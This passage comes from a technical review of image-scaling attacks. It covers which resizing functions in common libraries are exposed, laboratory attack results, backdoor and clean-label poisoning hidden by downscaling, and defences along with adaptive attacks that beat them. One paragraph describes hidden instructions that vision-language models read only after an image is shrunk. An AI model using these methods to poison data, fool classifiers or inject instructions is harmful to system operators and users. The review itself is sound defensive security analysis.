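Replacing a widening bicubic kernel with a widening bilinear one made little difference, but replacing it with a fixed-width bilinear kernel made a large difference, given that recent generators typically differed by less than 1 on this scale. The fixed-width outputs were still close to Pillow's, at nearly 38 dB, because ordinary photographs contain little of the fine detail that causes aliasing. A developer who checks an exposed function on normal pictures is therefore unlikely to notice a problem.

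PyTorch has two ways to resize images. Its image package, torchvision, passes images in Pillow's own format to Pillow, but it resizes tensors (the numerical arrays that networks process) with PyTorch's own code, which at the time used a fixed kernel width by default. This is why Parmar and colleagues found aliasing in PyTorch even though Quiring and colleagues had correctly listed it among the frameworks that resize with Pillow.

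### Default settings in 2020 and the cost of antialiasing

The default settings matter because many developers never change them. In 2019 and 2020, Caffe and tf.image defaulted to bilinear scaling with a fixed-width kernel. PyTorch also defaulted to bilinear, but with Pillow's wide kernel. Developers who called Pillow directly were more exposed until January 2020, because its default was nearest-neighbour.

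Lohn reviewed the common platforms in October 2020 and found TensorFlow and OpenCV vulnerable by default. Scikit-image, a Python library for image processing, had antialiasing on unless the developer disabled it. Lohn considered PyTorch less vulnerable because it used Pillow, but noted that an alternative version of torchvision used OpenCV for speed and was exposed by default.

Pillow's resistance to image-scaling attacks comes from its wide kernels, as Quiring and colleagues found in the code. Lohn attributed it instead to shrinking in several steps, which he described as Pillow's default, but this does not fit the library's own records. The 2.7.0 notes mention stepwise shrinking as a trick that users had needed before the kernels widened. Pillow added a two-step option in January 2020, but *7.0.0 (2020-01-02)* (2020) describes it as a way to save time, and it is off by default in the resize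 function.

Lohn also measured how antialiasing affects classification accuracy. He took 1,000 random pictures from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, resized each to 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, and hid a different one of the pictures, at 299 by 299, inside it. He then used TensorFlow to shrink the combined images for two classifiers, to 299 by 299 for Inception V3 and 224 by 224 for VGG16. The table shows how often each classifier's first guess matched the label of the visible or the hidden picture. The clean images contained no hidden picture, so their matches with a "hidden" label are due to chance.

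| Images | Antialiasing | Inception: visible | Inception: hidden | VGG16: visible | VGG16: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | off | 86.9% | 0.2% | 71.3% | 0.1% |
| Clean | on | 85.0% | 0.2% | 69.0% | 0.1% |
| Attack | off | 0.2% | 86.6% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| Attack | on | 82.1% | 0.3% | 67.7% | 0.1% |

On 1,000 clean images, antialiasing reduced accuracy by 1.9 percentage points for Inception and 2.3 for VGG16. Lohn attributes this to blurring, but part of the loss may instead come from a mismatch with the resizing used in training, the kind of effect that *SysNoise* measured. A network trained on antialiased images might lose less. With antialiasing, Inception no longer reported the hidden picture in attacked images. VGG16 also benefited, although the attack was not designed for its input size. Without antialiasing, it never reported the hidden picture, but stray pixels from that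 picture halved its accuracy on the visible one.

Lohn writes that antialiasing can also be orders of magnitude slower for large images, though he gives no timings. The pixel counts make this plausible. To shrink his sloth picture, a fixed-width bilinear function has to read at most 358,000 pixels, while an antialiased one has to read all 24.9 million, about 70 times as many. In 2015, the Pillow developers warned that their new filters could be slower and suggested nearest-neighbour scaling to anyone content with the old quality. Users who followed this advice would still have been exposed to scaling attacks, because nearest-neighbour scaling is vulnerable too.

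### Default settings in late 2026

Since then, several libraries have switched to safer defaults.

| Library and function | Default method | Antialiased by default? | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV, resize | Bilinear | No | – |
| Pillow, resize | Bicubic | Yes | 7.0.0 (January 2020) |
| torchvision, Resize, Pillow images | Bilinear | Yes | No version given |
| torchvision, Resize, tensors | Bilinear | Yes | 0.17 |
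| TensorFlow, tf.image.resize | Bilinear | No | – |
| Keras operations, image.resize | Bilinear | No | – |
| JAX, image.resize | None; the caller must choose | Yes, except nearest-neighbour | No version given |

OpenCV has changed least. According to *Geometric Image Transformations*, a page in the OpenCV 5.0 documentation, the resize function still defaults to bilinear interpolation and has no antialiasing option. The page recommends area scaling for shrinking an image because it generally looks best and avoids moiré patterns, the false stripes that aliasing produces. A developer who follows this advice for picture quality also gets protection against image-scaling attacks, but must select area scaling explicitly.

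Pillow 7.0.0 changed the default resizing method from nearest-neighbour scaling, which is highly exposed to scaling attacks, to bicubic scaling, which is far less exposed. Pillow still uses nearest-neighbour scaling for black-and-white images and for palette images, which store each pixel as an index into a short list of colours, because averaging two index numbers does not give an average colour. This could let an attacker choose the exposed method by choosing the file type. A palette PNG or GIF would have to reach the resize function before the program converted it to full colour, and the attack image could contain at most 256 colours. Programs that convert every file to RGB first do not have this weakness.

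In torchvision 0.13, PyTorch left antialiasing off by default for tensors but always on for Pillow images. By 0.16, PyTorch was warning that the two types could give different outputs and that this might significantly affect a network's performance. According to PyTorch's current *Resize* page, version 0.17 made the two consistent by turning antialiasing on by default for tensors. Developers can still turn it off for tensors, and older code that passes the value "None" also turns it off. A team whose network was trained on aliased images has some reason to keep antialiasing off, since PyTorch earlier advised training and serving a model with the same type of input.

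TensorFlow has had an antialiasing option since at least version 2.0, but Parmar and colleagues found in 2021 that it was off by default. According to the TensorFlow documentation, antialiasing is also off by default in the resize function of Keras, a programming interface that comes with TensorFlow. TensorFlow users can also choose area scaling, which weights each source pixel by the fraction of it that lies within the output pixel's footprint. According to TensorFlow, its area scaling is the same as OpenCV's.

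JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, and DALI, NVIDIA's data-loading library, both antialias by default when shrinking an image. In both JAX and torchvision, the antialiasing setting has no effect on nearest-neighbour scaling. Hugging Face's image processors, which prepare pictures for many openly available models, use Pillow or torchvision for resizing. Their bilinear and bicubic resizing is always antialiased with Pillow, but with torchvision tensors it depends on the setting the processor passes.

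### From a library function to a deployed service

Knowing a service's framework is not enough to tell which of these functions it calls. Xiao and colleagues found that sample programs for Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch all resized images without the programmer asking for it, so even a service's developers may not know which function it uses. A PyTorch service may resize Pillow images, tensors or, if it uses the alternative package that Lohn mentions, OpenCV arrays. It may also run an old version of torchvision, such as 0.16, which has the old tensor default.

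The scaling ratio matters as much as the function. If a service uses TensorFlow's fixed-width bilinear function to shrink pictures of at most 400 pixels a side to 299 pixels a side, the ratio is at most 1.34, so the kernel skips no pixels and a hidden picture would be plainly visible. If the same service accepts 4,000-pixel uploads, the ratio rises to 13.4 and the function uses at most 2.2% of the pixels. Attackers usually have to infer a commercial service's function and ratio from its responses to test images.

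## Laboratory tests of image-scaling attacks

In a laboratory test, researchers choose the resizing function, the output size and the classifier, so they don't have to guess anything about the pipeline. Such tests can measure how often an attack works when the attacker has every setting right, and whether people notice it, but not how often a real attacker would get the settings right.

### First tests on three frameworks

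Xiao and colleagues wrote a small image classification program for each of Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. All three programs used the GoogLeNet network, and the test image was the 672-by-224-pixel sheep that shrinks to a wolf, made with a tolerance ε of 1%. An attack succeeded if the scaled output stayed within that tolerance and the program reported a wolf. Attacks succeeded in all three frameworks with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling, which include each framework's default. Xiao and colleagues did not verify attacks on area or Lanczos scaling, and they warned readers not to consider an algorithm safe just because their automatic method had failed on it.

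The Caffe program's output for each crafted image matched its output for the picture hidden inside. GoogLeNet labelled the crafted sheep picture a white wolf with a score of 0.8890, the same score it gave the ordinary wolf picture, and the next four guesses also agreed to four decimal places. Xiao and colleagues then hid a cat in the sheep picture, and the scores again matched those for the plain cat picture. The attack controls which picture the classifier receives, but the classifier can still mislabel that picture. GoogLeNet's first guess for both the crafted image and the plain cat picture was a lynx, with "Egyptian cat" in third place.

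Using three scaling methods was probably a weaker test than it seems. At the sheep picture's horizontal ratio of 3, the bilinear and bicubic functions of OpenCV and TensorFlow act like nearest-neighbour scaling. If the versions that Xiao and colleagues used placed their kernels in the same way as later versions, the three successes with each of these two libraries are effectively one result. The methods would have behaved differently at a ratio that is not a whole number.

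A ratio of 3 in one direction also leaves little room to hide anything. By the earlier formula, replacing one column in three keeps the PSNR above 25 dB only if the wolf differs from the shrunken sheep by no more than about 25 brightness levels. Most unrelated photographs differ by far more. Xiao and colleagues picked the pair themselves and did not ask viewers whether the result looked like a sheep. Some of their other examples change only a detail, which is easier to conceal. In one, a car in the corner disappears when the picture shrinks, and in another a "no left turn" sign becomes a "turn left" sign.

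### Six hundred pairs of images

Quiring and colleagues replaced the hand-picked pair with 600 random pairs, each made up of a source image from ImageNet and a target image of a different class. The sample had 120 pairs in each of five bands of scaling ratio: 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, 5 to 7.5 and 7.5 to 10. Where the horizontal and vertical ratios differed, they used the smaller one to assign the band. They attacked the nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling functions of OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow, and left out Lanczos scaling because its results resembled those for bicubic.

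To check whether an attack had produced its target, the researchers ran the classifier VGG19 on both the target image and the downscaled attack image, then looked for a match between the top five classes for each. They used five because scaling the same picture by a different ratio can slightly change the top prediction. This rule is lenient, since two similar pictures can share a class in their top five. But it compares the output with VGG19's predictions for the target, so the classifier's ordinary mistakes don't count against the attack.

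By this measure the attacks succeeded against every function, though only 87% of the time against Pillow's bilinear scaling, because the solver found no attack image for some pairs. Overlapping kernels can make a target impossible to produce, but Quiring and colleagues don't explain why Pillow's bicubic kernels, which overlap even more, caused no such failures.

The age of VGG19, which dates from 2014, matters little here because the scaling step is the same whichever network follows it. Lohn's later test supports this, since Inception V3 recognised hidden pictures almost as often as ordinary ones. The library versions matter more, because some resizing functions have become safer since 2020, though OpenCV's default has not.

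### What people noticed

The classifier results, on which Pillow looks almost as vulnerable as OpenCV, don't measure whether people would notice the attack. An attacker could score 100% on that test by pasting the target over the source. Quiring and colleagues therefore also showed attack images to 36 people with different professional backgrounds. Each participant saw three images from every band of scaling ratio and said whether they could see the source class, the hidden target's class or an unrelated class, with more than one choice allowed. The attack counted as successful only if the participant chose the source class alone.

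| Library and method | Did VGG19 recognise the target? | Did people see the target? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV and TensorFlow, all three methods | Almost always | Mostly not, at ratios above 5 |
| Pillow, bilinear | In 87% of cases | Always |
| Pillow, bicubic | Almost always | Always |

Attacks on Pillow's bicubic function delivered the target to the classifier almost every time, but they all failed the second test because participants could see the target in the full-size image. The second test would be just as misleading on its own, since an unmodified photograph of a sheep would pass it. An attack therefore has to pass both tests with the same image. Quiring and colleagues don't give a combined rate, but nearly every attack on OpenCV and TensorFlow passed the first test, so the combined rate for those libraries must be close to the share of attack images in which participants missed the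 target.

People missed some attacks that would count as visible by PSNR. For an average difference of 100 brightness levels and a ratio of 5, the cost formula predicts a PSNR of 22 dB with nearest-neighbour scaling and 16 dB with a bilinear kernel centred between pixels, both below the 25 dB threshold for a strong match. The PSNR values that Quiring and colleagues measured followed the same trend as the human results, rising with the ratio and exceeding 25 dB for OpenCV and TensorFlow at higher ratios.

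The study averages its results over random pairs of source and target pictures, but a real attacker would not choose pairs at random. An attacker who can look for a source picture with colours and a layout similar to the target's should do better at every ratio. The study's highest band of scaling ratios also ends at 10, while a 4,000-by-3,000-pixel photograph shrinks by a ratio of at least 13.4 to fit VGG19's input. On a pipeline with a fixed kernel width, attacks hidden in such photographs should be harder to see than any in the study.

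The task had two biases that work in opposite directions. Participants chose from a list that included the hidden class, a hint that someone checking real files would not have. But an image full of strange dots counted as a success for the attacker if the participant could make out only the source. Quiring and colleagues don't report how many judgements they collected for each combination of library and method, so the precision of the individual results is unclear.

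Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024), in *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, gave people a more realistic task. Their 78 participants, mostly students with some background in computing, had to work out why a network that distinguishes cats from dogs was performing badly. They saw the network's design and a selection of its training images, every one of which was an attack image. Most participants suspected the images, but only 2 wrote that someone had tampered with them, and another 5 mentioned noise. Some complained that "the dogs had too many cat features", which may mean that they partly saw the hidden animal. After learning about the attack, 49% said they had considered the possibility of one, which is hard to reconcile with their written answers.

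The participants then looked for three attack images among seven pictures. On average, 57% of them marked each attack image and 37% marked each clean one. At those rates, about 54% of the marked pictures were attack images, compared with 43% if people had marked pictures at random. So a warning helped only a little, even though Kelly and colleagues had chosen contrasting pairs, which leave stronger traces. They don't report the scaling ratio, so their result can't be compared directly with the bands in the 2020 study. The first part of the survey also had no group that saw clean images, so it doesn't show how many people would have suspected tampering where there was none. Neither study tested professional annotators or content moderators, whose job is to look closely at pictures.

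### Hidden changes to training data

Concealment is especially useful in training data because people who check it may look at each picture for only a moment. Quiring and Rieck tested this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and a network with a 32-by-32-pixel input that they could retrain many times. They enlarged the pictures to 256 by 256 pixels and used TensorFlow's bilinear function to shrink them again. These conditions were close to ideal for an attacker, who had to control only one pixel in 64 at this scaling ratio of 8.

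In the backdoor experiment, the researchers placed a black square in the lower left corner of some training images and changed the labels of those images to a chosen class. They repeated this for all ten classes and averaged the results. With 5% of the training images altered, the network assigned almost every test image with a square to the chosen class, and its accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. The rates were the same when a scaling attack hid the square in the test images, and when it hid the square in the training images as well. This is expected because the downscaled images are nearly identical with and without the scaling attack.

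Hiding the square in the training pictures would also help an attacker outside the laboratory, who could conceal a trigger in pictures of road signs, wait for a company to train a model on them, and then put the physical trigger on a sign. At that stage the attack no longer depends on scaling. But hiding the square doesn't hide the false label, and an inspector could still notice a picture of a lorry labelled "cat".

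Clean-label poisoning avoids that problem because the altered images keep their correct labels. Quiring and Rieck blended the picture they wanted misclassified into training images at 30% strength, and tested 50 random pairs of classes. The network misclassified that picture more often as they altered more images, and hiding the blend with a scaling attack reduced the success rate only slightly. The attack is narrower than a backdoor because it causes only that one picture to be misclassified.

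Quiring and Rieck judged visibility from example images and did not test viewers. They found the blended picture impossible to notice even on close inspection, while the black square left unusual noise in its corner that a quick check might miss. The size of the brightness changes explains the difference. Blending at 30% strength reduces a difference of 100 brightness levels to 30, which gives a PSNR of about 37 dB at a ratio of 8. A black square on a bright background requires a change of around 200 levels, which lowers the PSNR within that corner to about 20 dB.

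The automatic detectors of the time had the opposite difficulty. Neither of the two that Xiao and colleagues had proposed could reliably detect the hidden square, because it changes too little of the picture. Both shrink an image, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original file. The first compares how often each brightness level occurs, and the second how far pixels of each level lie from the centre. With false alarms on 1% of clean images, the first caught 94.5% of the blended images and the second 48.2%. Quiring and Rieck then matched the brightness distribution of the hidden picture to that of the visible one, and both detection rates fell sharply.

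A much simpler check is to look at the training images after they have been resized to the network's input size, when the black square is visible. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that the method works only if the images are scaled, and that the trigger goes unnoticed if they are inspected before scaling.

Other researchers have extended hidden poisoning beyond classification. *TransCAB* (2022) adapts it to object detection, where a model must also locate each object. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Han, Yang and colleagues used two traffic cones, one upright and one fallen, as the trigger. They took a correctly annotated picture of a road bending right and altered it so that, when scaled down, it showed a road bending left with the cones beside it. The annotation still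 described the right-hand bend, so a network trained on such pictures learned to get the direction wrong whenever the cones appeared.

Han and colleagues report a success rate of about 96% on four lane detection models with less than 3% of the training data poisoned. They also evaluated a version with openly false annotations and no scaling attack. They tested both versions on real vehicles, and in one example, a model with the scaling-based backdoor mistook a right turn for a left turn.

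Han and colleagues also checked which resizing functions 21 open-source lane detection models used. Nine used OpenCV's bilinear or bicubic function, eleven used Pillow's, and one combined linear and nearest-neighbour interpolation. Han and colleagues present this as evidence of a common weakness, but participants in the 2020 study detected every attack on the two Pillow functions. For about half of these models, a person checking the training pictures would therefore probably notice the hidden road.

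### New attacks in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has changed the attack rather than repeating the 2020 measurements. In *Resolution Attack*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025) generate a new picture instead of altering an existing photograph. They use a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step, and give it two descriptions at once, one for the coarse structure and one for the fine detail. The resulting picture might show a guitar at full size and a dog when it is small. They report high success rates against five ImageNet classifiers, including VGG19 and ResNet-50.

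This approach should work with any resizing function, because averaging removes fine detail and keeps coarse structure. However, the attacker has somewhat less control, because the dog is part of the visible picture and a person who steps back from the screen may see it too. Yu and colleagues want people to recognise the dog in the small version.

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAA*, use resizing or JPEG compression to activate an adversarial example. They add two faint patterns to a picture. The coarse pattern misleads the classifier, and the fine one cancels this effect as long as the picture keeps its original size, so checking the uploaded file reveals nothing wrong. Resizing or compression removes much of the fine pattern and leaves the coarse one. Against classifiers hardened to resist adversarial examples, the pictures passed as normal before preprocessing in more than 84% of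 cases on average, and fooled the classifier afterwards in 96.3%. A person would see the same object throughout, so comparing the large and small pictures by eye would not reveal the attack.

Zhao and colleagues applied the idea of coarse hidden structure to text. They showed 300 textured scenes to four commercial vision-language models, at 512 by 512 pixels and in smaller copies. On average, the models missed the hidden instruction at full size but recovered it at 64 by 64 pixels in 58.75% of cases. This rate fell to 17.68% at 128 pixels, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. Area scaling did not stop the attack, which is consistent with the text lying in the coarse structure. However, every classifier and assistant described so far, except the CIFAR-10 network, takes inputs much larger than 64 pixels a side. At 224 pixels, the input size of VGG19 and ResNet-50, the attack failed in more than 90%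 of cases.

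## Laboratory tests of robust scaling and image reconstruction

A defender can prevent image-scaling attacks without changing the model. Robust scaling shrinks images with a function that uses every input pixel, so no small set of pixels controls the result. Image reconstruction keeps the vulnerable scaling function but first replaces the pixels it will read with values estimated from their neighbours. Quiring and colleagues tested both defences in 2020. They aimed for prevention because a system that only detects attacks must still do something with the rejected image. They tested the defences first against the standard attack, then against an adaptive attacker who could choose both the original image and the one that appears after scaling.

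### Attacks designed for robust scaling

The standard attack on Pillow's widening kernels changes so many pixels that people can see the target. Quiring and colleagues therefore tested a more limited attack. For each output pixel, the attacker could set two source pixels to any value but change the others by at most 10 brightness levels. In tests on 120 pairs of images with scaling ratios between 4 and 5, the attack never worked against bilinear scaling. It worked once (0.83%) against bicubic scaling, but that image showed obvious traces of the target. In most cases no solution existed.

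The kernel weights probably explain this. At a ratio of 4.5, the two central pixels of Pillow's bilinear kernel have about 40% of the weight along one axis. Lowering both from 200 to 0 reduces the output by about 80 levels, and the small changes to the other pixels reduce it by about 6 more. The total reduction is too small to turn a bright area black.

Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks on area scaling. The first spreads the change evenly over all the pixels in a block until their average reaches the target value. The second changes as few pixels as possible, setting them to 0 or 255 one at a time. Both attacks always produced the target after scaling, but the target was also visible in every full-size image. The average PSNR was 8.6 dB for the first attack and 6.7 dB for the second, which changed about half of the pixels in most images and 28% in a few.

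Concentrating the change in fewer pixels doesn't help. If every pixel in a block has the value 150 and the target average is 50, lowering each pixel by 100 gives a mean squared error of 10,000. Setting two thirds of the pixels to 0 produces the same average but a mean squared error of 15,000, which lowers the PSNR by 1.8 dB, close to the measured gap of 1.9 dB.

The attacker can also look for a source that already resembles the target. Quiring and colleagues searched for the source closest to each target and reported the 100 best pairs. The average PSNR rose to 16 dB for the even change and 12 dB for the concentrated one, but the target was still visible in every image. To reach 25 dB against area scaling, the shrunken source and the target would have to differ by only about 14 brightness levels, which rules out most unrelated pairs.

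The researchers judged the visibility of attacks on area scaling themselves, since the participants in their visibility study did not judge these images. This matters most for the selected pairs, whose average of 16 dB is slightly above the 15 dB threshold for a failed attack. But the conclusion also rests on the earlier formula for attack difficulty, by which no kernel confined to its own block makes the attack harder than area scaling does.

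Robust scaling averages the attacker's pixels into the result instead of removing them, so traces of the hidden picture remain. In Lohn's test, the scaling ratio was 6.7 and the attacker had changed four pixels in each block of about 45, which left the hidden picture at roughly 9% of its strength. Lohn thinks these traces probably explain why Inception, with antialiasing on, was slightly less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Quiring and colleagues found that robust scaling stopped the classifier from predicting the attacker's target class but did not always restore the original class. They developed image reconstruction partly for this reason.

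### Reconstructing the pixels that the scaler reads

To reconstruct an image, the defender works out which pixels the scaling function will read, as the attacker does, and draws a window around each one, 2βₕ pixels wide and 2βᵥ pixels high. The defender excludes from the window all other pixels that the function will read, because the attacker may have changed them too. The selective median filter then replaces the central pixel with the median of the remaining values, and the selective random filter replaces it with one of them at random. Scaling then proceeds as usual.

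The following window is an invented example for nearest-neighbour scaling at a ratio of 2, with one colour channel. The scaling function reads the four pixels in bold, which an attacker has darkened. The defender wants to repair the one with value 40.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 118 | 122 | 125 | 121 |
| Row 2 | 120 | **40** | 128 | **45** |
| Row 3 | 119 | 124 | 131 | 126 |
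| Row 4 | 122 | **30** | 130 | **38** |

Without the bold values, twelve remain, listed here in ascending order: 118, 119, 120, 121, 122, 122, 124, 125, 126, 128, 130 and 131. The sixth is 122 and the seventh is 124, so the median is 123, which replaces the 40. The random filter would instead insert one of the twelve values at random. The defender then repairs the other three bold pixels in the same way, each with its own window.

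The more of the image a scaling function reads, the more important it is to leave the other pixels it reads out of the median. Fixed-width bicubic scaling at a ratio of 6 reads 44% of the pixels, and an attacker could easily shift a median that included them. At a ratio of 4 or less, this kernel usually reads every pixel, which leaves none to reconstruct from. Hiding a picture is also harder at these ratios.

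Quiring and colleagues applied both filters to the attack images from their earlier experiment that had produced the target and still looked like the source. After filtering, none of these images produced its target. The table shows how often VGG19's prediction matched its prediction for the original picture, with ranges across the libraries tested.

| Scaling method | Median, attacked | Median, clean | Random, attacked | Random, clean |
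|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 99.6–100% | 99.0–99.6% | 88.1–89.3% | 89.1–90.4% |
| Bilinear | 100% | 98.9–99.4% | 97.7% | 97.7–98.0% |
| Bicubic | 100% | 99.2–99.4% | 91.4–91.7% | 92.0–93.4% |

The median filter changed about 1% of predictions on clean images. The random filter changed 2% to 11%, because it adds noise. How much of that noise reaches the model depends on the scaling kernel. Nearest-neighbour scaling passes on each random value unchanged, while bilinear scaling averages up to four of them. Bicubic scaling reads more pixels but gives most of the weight to a few, so it passes on less noise than nearest-neighbour scaling and more than bilinear. The three methods rank in the same order by the sum of their squared weights, which determines how much an image must be altered to hide a picture in it.

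*Decamouflage* criticises reconstruction for degrading the image. VGG19's predictions hardly support this criticism for the median filter, but they may not reveal every kind of damage. A median filter can erase a thin line that covers less than half of its window. This seldom stops a classifier from recognising a dog, but it could impair a model that reads small print.

Reconstruction also takes time. For an image reduced from 1,792 to 224 pixels a side with nearest-neighbour scaling, the median filter processes 50,176 windows of 256 pixels each, or 12.8 million values per colour channel. With bilinear scaling, it processes up to four times as many. The random filter uses only one value per window, so its running time does not depend on the scaling ratio. Quiring and colleagues timed the methods on 2,000 images using a server processor. Area scaling and both filters took much longer than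 plain nearest-neighbour scaling, but the filters were still almost ten times as fast as a pass through VGG19. On a graphics processor, the network would run faster and the filter would account for a larger share of the total time.

### Attacks designed for the two filters

An adaptive attacker can try to make the filter output the target value. In the example window, the median has to fall from 123 to 40, so seven of the twelve remaining pixels must be 40 or darker. The smallest change is to lower the seven darkest pixels, whose values range from 118 to 124. In large windows, the share of pixels the attacker must change approaches one half, or less if some pixels already lie beyond the target value. Against the random filter, the attacker instead raises the odds that the filter picks the target value. If half of the window has that value, the filter inserts it half of the time.

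Quiring and colleagues ran both attacks with different limits on the share of pixels that the attacker could change in each window. The median filter largely withstood the attacks until the limit reached about 40%, and the random filter required even more changes. Some attacks on the median filter produced the target with only 20% of the pixels changed, but the attack images were visibly a mixture of source and target. Participants in a user study identified the vast majority of these attacks. They missed the target in a few cases, which Quiring and colleagues attributed to distortion so strong that the content was hard to recognise.

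The number of ways the random filter can reconstruct an image is a poor measure of the filter's security, because an attacker doesn't need to guess the combination. Filling the windows with suitable values is enough. Quiring and colleagues put the number at 4 million for an output of 200 by 200 pixels at a ratio of 5, which they get by multiplying 40,000 pixels by about 100 choices each. Because the choices are independent, the real number is closer to 100 to the power of 40,000.

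Quiring and colleagues concluded from these results that reconstruction protects against "all possible attack variants", but their analysis supports a narrower claim. They proved that their attack on the median filter makes the fewest and smallest changes possible only for windows that do not overlap, and their filter deliberately uses overlapping ones. They also noted that they could not derive a general lower limit on the damage, since it depends on how far the median is from the target value. That distance is usually large for two unrelated photographs, but an attacker who needs only a small change to each output pixel has a much easier task.

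### Attacking the scaler and the model together

*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) studies an attacker who wants to make an ordinary adversarial example rather than hide a second picture. The attacker places the change where the scaling function will read it, aiming for a smaller visible change or fewer queries to the target system.

The attacker sees only the label the system returns. They must first identify the scaling function and any filter applied before it, which Gao and colleagues expect to take hundreds of queries. The attacker can then reuse this information in every later attack on the same system.

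The main attack builds on HopSkipJump, an existing method for finding adversarial examples from labels alone. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and repeats these steps:

1. Move the image towards the original until the label is about to change back.
2. Send many copies with small amounts of random noise and record which ones the model misclassifies.
3. Use the answers to estimate which direction leads further into the wrong class.
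4. Take a step in that direction and start again.

If the attacker applies this method directly to a large image, most of the noise falls on pixels that the scaling function ignores. Gao and colleagues changed only the noise, which they draw at the model's input size before calculating how the large image would have to change to produce it. Solving this exactly for every noise sample would take too long, so they use a single gradient, the direction in which the error falls fastest. Without a filter, this spreads each noise value over the source pixels in proportion to their kernel weights, the same rule that hides a picture with the smallest change. In a test on 50 face images, the approximation was almost as good as the exact solution, with a typical change of 1.72 compared with 1.68.

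These numbers are Euclidean norms (the square root of the sum of squared changes), calculated with pixel values between 0 and 1. Gao and colleagues divide them by the scaling ratio to make images of different sizes comparable. For a model with an input of 224 by 224 pixels, a norm of 1.0 means a typical change of about 0.7 brightness levels, which is too small to notice. Hiding one picture in another under area scaling took changes of around 95 levels.

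For the main experiment, Gao and colleagues used ImageNet pictures of 672 by 672 pixels, OpenCV's bilinear function and a ResNet-50 classifier. They compared their attack with the original version, which they ran on the classifier alone with images already at its input size. They repeated the experiment with Sign-OPT, another method that uses only labels. The table shows the results after 10,000 queries per image. An attack counts as successful if it produces a wrong label with a norm of at most 1.0.

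| What the attacker faces | HopSkipJump: norm | HopSkipJump: success | Sign-OPT: norm | Sign-OPT: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 1.78 | 33.0% | 1.79 | 30.5% |
| Undefended scaling | 0.45 | 74.0% | 0.57 | 66.3% |
| Median filter, unadapted attack | 6.01 | 19.0% | 5.07 | 20.8% |
| Median filter, adapted attack | 1.24 | 39.2% | 1.44 | 34.4% |

Undefended scaling greatly reduced the change the attack had to make to the image. The reduction depends partly on the image size, because at a ratio of 3 OpenCV's bilinear function acts like nearest-neighbour scaling. In that case, the earlier formula predicts that the change shrinks by a factor equal to the ratio. A second experiment, with photographs of faces and a model that detects an open mouth, fits this prediction well. After 10,000 queries, the norm of the change was 5.26 for the model alone, 1.73 at a ratio of 3 and 1.03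 at a ratio of 5, reductions by factors of 3.0 and 5.1. At a ratio of 4, the bilinear kernel falls between pixels and the predicted factor is only 2.

### Why small changes pass through the median filter

The example window also shows that the median is hard to shift by a large amount but easy to shift by a small one. An attacker can lower it from 123 to 120 by changing the pixels with the values 121, 122, 122 and 124 to 120. The sum of squared changes is 1 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 25. If the filter averaged the same twelve pixels instead, lowering its output by 3 would require a sum of at least 108, reached by lowering every pixel by 3.

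The filter nevertheless hindered the attack at first, because a median often does not respond when one value changes. In the list 1, 2, 3, raising the middle value past 3 has no further effect, so the attacker alters the image more visibly without changing the median. This weakened the unadapted attack in the table. Gao and colleagues solved the problem by calculating the gradient as if the filter took a weighted average of the middle 60% of the values, with more weight on those close to the median, while the system under attack still used the real median.

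With this adaptation, the attack again needed smaller changes than an attack on the classifier alone. Gao and colleagues count the median filter and three detectors among the defences that fail for this reason. But the filter still removed most of the attack's advantage. After 10,000 queries, the success rate of HopSkipJump was 74.0% with undefended scaling, 39.2% with the filter and 33.0% against the classifier alone. After 20,000 queries, the rates were 90.0%, 67.0% and 53.0%, so the advantage that remained with the filter was larger.

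The random filter gave the attacker no such advantage. Gao and colleagues show that when every pixel in a window is equally likely to replace the central one, the expected output is the average of the window, as in area scaling. Their derivation leaves out the rule that excludes other pixels the scaler reads, but this rule only reduces the weight of the pixels an attacker would most like to use. Knowing the filter therefore did not help the attacker find pixels where a small change would be enough. This held even in a white-box test, in which the attacker knew the model's weights and could compute its gradients.

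Robust scaling also resisted white-box attacks. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* found that attacking the whole pipeline worked no better than attacking the model alone when the pipeline used OpenCV's area scaling or Pillow's bilinear scaling. This agrees with the formula for attack effort, under which area scaling does not reduce the effort at any scaling ratio. The paper recommends using a scaling function that is robust by design and avoiding filters added in front of a vulnerable one.

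An attacker could also work in two stages, first making an ordinary adversarial example at the small size and then hiding it with a standard image-scaling attack. The combined attack did better with 5,000 queries than this two-stage attack did with 20,000. Adversarial examples found from labels alone lie close to the point where the label changes, so a small error in the hidden copy can make them fail. Under the median filter, extra queries made the two-stage attack worse because they produced examples even closer to that point.

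### The test on a commercial service

Gao and colleagues also attacked the image analysis service of the Chinese company Tencent, which, according to earlier research, shrank images with OpenCV's bilinear function. They used 100 ImageNet pictures whose first label the service had scored above 50%, and counted an attack as successful when that score fell below 10%. The attack itself used only the final label. The 3,000 queries for each picture cost $1.18.

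| Queries | Ordinary attack: norm | Ordinary attack: success | Scaling-aware attack: norm | Scaling-aware attack: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.57 | 10.9% | 4.24 | 25.9% |
| 2,000 | 6.64 | 18.2% | 2.93 | 43.1% |
| 3,000 | 7.42 | 21.8% | 1.92 | 51.7% |

An attack succeeds here if its norm is at most 2.0, which corresponds to a typical change of about 1.3 brightness levels. The ordinary attack's norm rose between 2,000 and 3,000 queries, although more queries should lower it, so the individual figures are probably noisy. But the scaling-aware attack succeeded more than twice as often at every stage.

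Gao and colleagues also built adversarial examples on their own classifier and sent them to Tencent's service. Accounting for the scaling step again raised the success rate. The images fooled the service only when the classifier used to make them had been hardened against adversarial examples. Neither test shows a defence failing in practice, because nothing suggests that Tencent had one in front of its scaling function.

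### Two threats and two standards of success

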